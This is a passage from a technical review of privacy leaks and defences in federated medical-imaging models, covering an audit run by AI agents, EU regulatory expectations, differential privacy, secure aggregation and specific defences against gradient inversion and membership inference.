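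The tests covered membership inference, the accuracy of the clinical model's stated probabilities, and two ways of changing a patient's data to alter the prediction. Each AI model audited six clinical models three times each, for a total of 54 runs in June 2026. Three of the clinical models diagnosed breast cancer, and three predicted deaths in intensive care.

| AI model | Successful audits | Average commands per audit | Total cost |
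|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

GPT-4o ended five sessions without saving a report and saved one empty file. In its other failure, it got all four test results right but combined them wrongly, reporting a score of 35 instead of 57. Neither of the two newer models made such mistakes. Claude took about 25 minutes for all six audits.

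The study shows that AI agents can carry out a specified audit cheaply and reliably. It provides almost no evidence that they can find a privacy leak, because there was hardly one to find. The audit converts the accuracy of the membership attack, $a$, into a resistance score:

$$s = 1 - 2(a - 0.5)$$

The lowest correct score for any of the six models was 0.965, which means the attack was right less than 52% of the time. Answers within 0.10 counted as correct, so an agent could have received full marks for that part by writing 1.0 every time without running the attack.

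The agents also worked from an outline of each attack, and the clinical models were all simple ones, such as logistic regression and decision trees. The successful attack that the NIST genomics entrant built with GPT-4o is better evidence that AI can help find a leak.

The audit would probably miss the most exposed patients. It measures average accuracy on at most 200 members and 200 non-members. If one patient in 1,000 is highly exposed, a sample of 200 members has only about an 18% chance of including one. Membership inference also makes up just 25% of the overall score. A model that revealed every patient's membership could still get 75 if it did perfectly on the other tests, a score rated "conditional" on Eniolade's scale, above "not recommended". A hospital that uses such an audit to assess privacy should look at the membership result separately.

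### What European regulators expect

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this kind of testing in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. Developers sometimes argue that a trained model is anonymous and therefore no longer subject to data-protection law. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

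Under the Opinion, developers should document their tests, and regulators should consider the number, frequency and quality of those tests. The attacks to cover include membership and attribute inference, reproduction of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. The Opinion also states that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documents don't show that the developers took effective steps to make the model anonymous, a regulator may conclude that the developers have failed in their duty to demonstrate compliance.

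The Opinion sets no numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act has none for memorisation, reconstruction or membership inference either, as Tonekaboni and colleagues point out in their 2026 review. An average AUC of 0.51 might look insignificant even when the AUCs for some patients are high.

Under US law, by contrast, hospitals usually treat records as de-identified once they have removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided they don't actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. According to the same review, evidence that a model reproduces patient information could cast doubt on whether a hospital meets that condition, though how the rule applies to models is still uncertain. A hospital that audits its model and finds a leak might therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that hasn't done an audit.

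## Which defences reduce the leak, and at what cost?

Federations rely mainly on differentially private training and secure aggregation. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change the model, but usually lowers accuracy. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server with almost no loss of accuracy, but doesn't protect the finished model. Researchers have also designed defences against particular attacks. These often preserve accuracy better, but most of the evidence for them comes from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence.

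### Differentially private training

A hospital that trains with differential privacy changes each training step as follows:

1. It picks a batch of X-rays and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$, without changing its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry of the total, and divides by the batch size, $B$.
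4. It adjusts the weights with this noisy average and updates a running total of epsilon.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$, the hospital uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose $C$ is 1 and three X-rays have gradients of length 0.5, 0.8 and 4. The hospital leaves the first two alone and cuts the third to a quarter of its length. Without clipping, the noise would have to hide the largest gradient that any patient could produce, and there is no upper limit on that.

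The guarantee covers the whole training procedure. Adding or removing any one record can make a result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance, $\delta$, for rare failures. Ziegler and colleagues explain that $\delta$ should be smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 5,000 X-rays and a $\delta$ of 1/5,000, a procedure that published one X-ray at random would satisfy the definition.

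Every step reveals a little more, so epsilon grows during training. Adding up the epsilons of single steps greatly overstates the total. Ziegler and colleagues used a tighter method, Rényi differential privacy. For $T$ steps that each use all the records, it gives

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha > 1}\left[\frac{\alpha T}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

The software tries many values of $\alpha$ and keeps the lowest epsilon. With 100 steps, a $\sigma$ of 10 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, epsilon is 5.3, whereas adding up the epsilons of 100 single steps would give about 48. Small random batches lower epsilon further, because most steps then don't use a given record.

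The server cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee by processing a noisy update. If each hospital adds its own noise, the guarantee also holds against a server that sends out a maliciously crafted model, because clipping limits each record's influence on the update whatever the model's weights are.

### What a given epsilon prevents

As in the audit with planted records, a membership attack's true-positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, ignoring $\delta$. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.3% of members at $\varepsilon = 1$, 2% at $\varepsilon = 3$, and 40% at $\varepsilon = 6$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the bound exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. Real attacks usually find far fewer members than these bounds allow.

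Stopping a reconstruction can take much less noise than stopping membership inference. Suppose a hospital trains a network of 7 million weights on a single X-ray, whose clipped gradient has length $C$, with a $\sigma$ of 1. Someone testing membership already has the X-ray, so they can compute its gradient and combine the evidence from all 7 million entries. Along the gradient's direction, the signal is as large as the noise, which gives an AUC of about 0.76. Someone trying to reconstruct the X-ray doesn't know that direction. A typical entry of the gradient is only $C/\sqrt{7{,}000{,}000}$, and the noise on it is about 2,600 times larger. A generative prior offsets some of this disadvantage by narrowing the search.

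### Protecting a record, a patient or a hospital

The guarantee is stronger if it covers more than one record at a time.

| What the guarantee covers | What to clip | Attacks it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | Each record's gradient | Membership inference and reconstruction for a single scan | Tests for a patient with many scans; GAN images of a class |
| All of a patient's records | The combined gradient of those records | Tests for whether anyone trained on that person's data | Facts about the hospital's patients as a group |
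| All of a client's records | The client's whole update | Tracing a record to one hospital; GAN imitation of a class that only one hospital holds | Patterns that many hospitals share |

A record-level privacy guarantee weakens with each scan a patient contributes, so it offers little protection to a woman with 18 mammograms. Patient-level protection would solve this within one hospital. But if three hospitals each give the same patient an epsilon of 1, her total can reach 3, and the hospitals may not know that she is a patient at all three.

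Covering a whole client takes the most noise, which made Suri and colleagues' handwriting model much less accurate.

### Accuracy and reconstruction on medical images

Ziegler and colleagues' 2022 simulation of 36 hospitals was an early test of how adding noise affects both the leak and diagnostic performance. Each hospital added record-level noise during its own training, for at most ten rounds. To choose the clipping limit without looking at private data, the researchers trained on separate X-rays and used the median gradient length, which was 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.62 for ResNet50. The table shows how well the models diagnosed X-rays and how closely the server could reconstruct a hospital's only training image after several rounds.

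| Epsilon | DenseNet121, diagnostic AUC | DenseNet121, reconstruction | ResNet50, diagnostic AUC | ResNet50, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.935 | 11.7 dB | 0.938 | 18.4 dB |
| 10 | 0.925 | 6.6 dB | 0.861 | 7.2 dB |
| 6 | 0.937 | 6.5 dB | 0.764 | 7.1 dB |
| 3 | 0.854 | 6.5 dB | 0.711 | 7.1 dB |
| 1 | 0.800 | 6.4 dB | 0.622 | 8.5 dB |

Every differential privacy setting tested stopped the reconstruction attack. Even at an epsilon of 10, the reconstructions showed nothing recognisable, and a model used to predict the patients' sex from them did no better than guessing. Stricter settings therefore gave no extra protection against this attack, and they greatly reduced accuracy. They might have helped against membership inference, but the researchers didn't test that.

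At the five largest hospitals, DenseNet121's AUC fell by 0.03 on average at epsilons of 10 and 6, and by 0.06 at 3. The averages across all hospitals show no loss at an epsilon of 6, but they count every hospital equally, and some had only three test X-rays. ResNet50 did much worse than DenseNet121, possibly because it has over three times as many weights, each of which receives noise. The extra weights and a higher clipping limit make its total noise vector more than 2.5 times as long. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that DenseNet121's densely connected design may also help.

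A newer study gives a less reassuring picture of the same epsilon. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*, give more noise to images that are easier to reconstruct. Before training, each hospital runs gradient inversion on its own images and measures the SSIM of each result. It then divides its privacy budget so that image $i$ receives

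$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, \frac{e^{-a R_i}}{\sum_j e^{-a R_j}}$$

where $R_i$ is the image's share of the hospital's total SSIM and $a$ sets how strongly the noise depends on it. With three images whose SSIMs are 0.88, 0.65 and 0.47, and $a$ set to 1, the shares of the budget are 30%, 33% and 37%. With 1,000 images, each $R_i$ is only about 0.001, so $a$ has to be very large to make any difference.

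The researchers used chest X-rays to simulate ten hospitals and compared the method with two earlier forms of differentially private training. Each batch contained one image, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

| Epsilon | Earlier methods, accuracy | Earlier methods, SSIM of reconstruction | Sensitivity-aware, accuracy | Sensitivity-aware, SSIM of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42–45% | 0.08–0.09 | 59% | 0.06 |
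| 5 | 56–60% | 0.32–0.35 | 71% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 86–87% | 0.53–0.54 | 90% | 0.47 |

The new method did better on both measures at every setting. But most undefended X-rays had an SSIM of 0.5 to 0.6, so none of the three methods gave much protection at an epsilon of 10, the setting that had completely stopped the attack in 2022. The new method did better with batches of 32, keeping the SSIM below 0.15 at 80% accuracy.

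The attack may be one reason for the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues used Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method, which also exploits batch-normalisation statistics. Adding noise to the gradients doesn't hide those statistics. Ziegler and colleagues had frozen the normalisation layers.

The epsilons may not be comparable either. The standard definition limits the privacy loss for each record separately, but Zheng and colleagues add up the budgets of different images in their proof. They don't add up the loss over repeated training steps, and they treat the budgets as fixed although the hospital calculates them from private images. The accuracy and SSIM figures are more informative than the stated epsilon.

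The method also has a clinical drawback. If unusual scans are the easiest to reconstruct, the model will learn least from the kinds of patients it has the fewest examples of.

Das, Amini and Wu (2024), in *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data*, built MedPFL, a framework for testing attacks and defences on skin images, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. They tried different levels of random noise and concluded that adding noise may not always protect medical images. This is consistent with the theory of differential privacy, in which noise carries a formal guarantee only if the hospital also clips the gradients and adds enough noise. A noise level of 0.01 would obscure a gradient whose entries are around 0.0001, but would hardly affect one whose entries are around 1.

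### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Secure aggregation lets the server add up updates that it can't read. In the pneumonia federation, the three hospitals returned 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 for one model weight and count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the average. Each hospital first multiplies its value by its percentage, which gives 0.30, 0.06 and 0.08.

Every pair of hospitals then agrees on a secret random number, or mask. One hospital adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7.

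| Hospital | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 + 5 + 2 | 7.30 |
| B | 0.06 − 5 + 7 | 2.06 |
| C | 0.08 − 2 − 7 | −8.92 |
| Total | | 0.44 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the same 0.44 as before. Real systems do the arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks completely random.

Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues (2024) used a different method, secret sharing, in *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection*. Each hospital splits its update into random pieces that add up to the true value, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and sends only that total to the server. As with masks, this is useful only if at least three hospitals take part.

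In one study, researchers trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans of 618 people. With three similar hospitals, its accuracy was 83.3% on pooled data, 82.9% with ordinary federated learning and 82.1% with secure aggregation. Across six such comparisons, secure aggregation reduced accuracy by 0 to 0.8 percentage points relative to ordinary federated learning, less than the variation between runs. The loss probably comes from rounding, since secure aggregation requires numbers with a fixed number of digits.

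A membership attack like Shokri and colleagues' succeeded against one hospital's unprotected model and failed once secure aggregation hid that model. The cryptography guarantees that the server can't see that hospital's update, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked. Mitrovska and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who doesn't care which hospital holds the record could do just as well with secure aggregation as without it.

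Raggio and colleagues found a similar benefit in their MRI-to-CT federation, where secure aggregation made FedMIA far less successful. The average error of the artificial CT scans changed by less than 2 Hounsfield units (the scale of CT brightness) at four of five centres. At the fifth, the error fell by 6 units, which must reflect chance differences between training runs, because hiding the updates can't improve a model. They measured no extra computation or communication with four clients, though they expect some in larger federations. They didn't test differential privacy, partly because small errors in these scans carry over into radiation doses.

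Secure aggregation can't protect the finished model because it leaves that model unchanged, so the server in the example still ends up with 0.44. MedLeak showed that a malicious server can also get around the masks during training.

It can also interfere with other defences. Raggio and colleagues recommend it alongside a method that takes the median of the hospitals' updates, which limits the damage from a hospital that sends corrupted ones. An ordinary server can't compute the median of updates it can't read, so using both would require a more complex protocol.

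Secure aggregation and differential privacy work well together. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the hospitals' updates, so ten hospitals can each add about a third of the noise that the sum needs. This is enough because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributors. But if nine of the hospitals collude and subtract their own noise, the last hospital has only its own noise to protect it, about a third of the intended amount.

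### Defences against particular attacks

An attacker who knows how a defence works can often tailor an attack to it. In one approach, the attacker applies the same defence to every trial image during gradient inversion, so that the trial gradients resemble the protected gradient. Proofs of differential privacy or secure aggregation already assume that the attacker knows the method, but defences without such a proof need to be tested against an attacker who does.

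*Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) presents a defence that identifies which parts of an image are most exposed. Each hospital uses a GAN to try to reconstruct its own images from its update. Where the reconstruction is accurate, the hospital adds more noise to the original image, but it adds less in the areas that the model uses for diagnosis. It then trains on the noisy images.

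The Shadow defence was tested in a federation of nine clients against two attacks, a GAN-based attack by Jeon and colleagues and a pixel search by Hatamizadeh and colleagues. These are the results on chest X-rays. F1 measures how well the model diagnoses them, with 1 being perfect.

| Defence | Diagnostic F1 | SSIM, GAN-based attack | SSIM, pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
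| Differential privacy, one setting | 0.860 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Shadow | 0.967 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

On images of the back of the eye, Shadow reduced the SSIM from 0.41 to 0.25 and 0.28 and lowered F1 by about one point. The benefit depends on the measure, though. Against the pixel search on X-rays, PSNR was 17.1 decibels with and without the defence.

The gain may also shrink against an attacker who knows about the defence. A hospital that uses Shadow trains on noisy X-rays, so even a perfect attack would recover a noisy X-ray, which scores badly against the clean original. The attacker could then try to remove the noise, as Schwethelm and colleagues did with a diffusion model. Jiang, Ma and Yang say that one step of their noise calculation is hard to reverse "unless the mapping function is known in advance". An attacker might know it, because they have published their code and hospitals in a federation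 normally share their software. In their main experiments, they did not test an attack designed around the defence.

Shadow also takes computing time, because every hospital has to train and update a GAN. The researchers report a large drop in the model's accuracy on photographs of faces.

Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks for Biomedical Images via Learnable Data Perturbation*, add the noise inside the network instead. The hospital attaches a decoder that tries to rebuild each image from the network's noisy internal values. It trains the rest of the network to classify images correctly while keeping the decoder's output as unlike the original as possible:

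$$\ell = \ell_{\text{classification}} + a\,|r|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the original image and the decoder's version, and $a$ sets how much weight privacy gets.

On images of blood cells 28 pixels across, reconstructions had a PSNR of 6.0 to 6.6 decibels, compared with 7.0 to 11.2 for an earlier defence called BiDO, with similar accuracy of around 90%. The improvement may make little practical difference, because at 7 decibels the typical error is already 45% of the full brightness range, and the researchers could see nothing useful in BiDO's reconstructions either.

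They also report that their method reduced the attacker's accuracy in classifying reconstructed images by 12.5%. The attack reconstructed eight images at a time, so 12.5% is one image in eight. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 12.5% to zero, while random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time. They acknowledge that an attacker may learn how a defence works during training, and leave this problem to future work.

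*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some clients form a coalition to defend against membership inference. In each round of the method, called CoFedMID, every member trains on only some of its classes, so that training uses each record less often. Members later bring back some omitted records, choosing those that help accuracy most, and discourage overconfident predictions on them. Finally, they add noise that cancels out when the server averages their updates.

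The researchers tested two defended clients out of ten on CIFAR-100, using seven attacks that follow the model over many rounds.

| Defence | Average AUC, seven attacks | Average AUC without SeqMIA | AUC of SeqMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Differential privacy | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| CoFedMID | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

These averages are calculated from the individual results; the paper reports a slightly lower average for CoFedMID, 0.52. Both defences reduce accuracy by about one percentage point, and CoFedMID's advantage comes entirely from its results against one attack, SeqMIA. None of the results come from medical data.

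CoFedMID requires every coalition member to be honest. With two equally weighted members, if one adds 0.3 to a weight, the other must subtract 0.3 for the noise to cancel, so each knows the other's noise exactly. The paper also describes each client as adding the same number to every weight it alters. A server that knew this might estimate the number from the weights' shared shift and remove it. Bai and colleagues' design goals include resistance to attackers who try to bypass the defence, but the seven attacks in the table are standard.

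They also found that a defence can backfire if only some clients use it. The defence made those clients' records harder to distinguish from records outside the federation, but easier to distinguish from the records of undefended clients, whose models had trained differently. If only one hospital uses a defence, the server may therefore be able to trace a patient to that hospital more easily.

The table below rates the evidence for each type of defence. "Strong" means a proof or consistent test results, and "weak" means few tests or tests only against attackers who were unaware of the defence.

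| Attack | Differential privacy | Secure aggregation | Defences against particular attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on the finished model | Strong evidence that it helps at a small epsilon, from a proof and tests on medical data; mixed evidence at 10 | Strong evidence that it doesn't help, because the model is the same | Weak evidence for CoFedMID, from ordinary photographs |
| Membership inference by a server that sees each update | Strong evidence at a small epsilon, from a proof; mixed results at 10 and above | Strong evidence that it helps, from a proof and two small medical studies | Weak evidence for CoFedMID, from ordinary photographs |
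| Gradient inversion by an honest-but-curious server | Strong evidence with enough noise; conflicting results on X-rays at an epsilon of 10 | Strong evidence that it hides single updates, from a proof; less protection in tiny federations | Weak evidence for Shadow and learned perturbation |
| Reconstruction by a malicious server | Strong evidence if hospitals add enough noise themselves, from a proof; light noise has failed in tests | Strong evidence that it can fail, from MedLeak | Very little evidence |
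| GAN imitation of a class by another client | Strong theoretical reason to expect no help from record-level protection; client-level protection should help if one client holds the class | Moderate evidence that it doesn't help, because the attack uses only the shared model | Weak evidence for detectors, from digits and faces |
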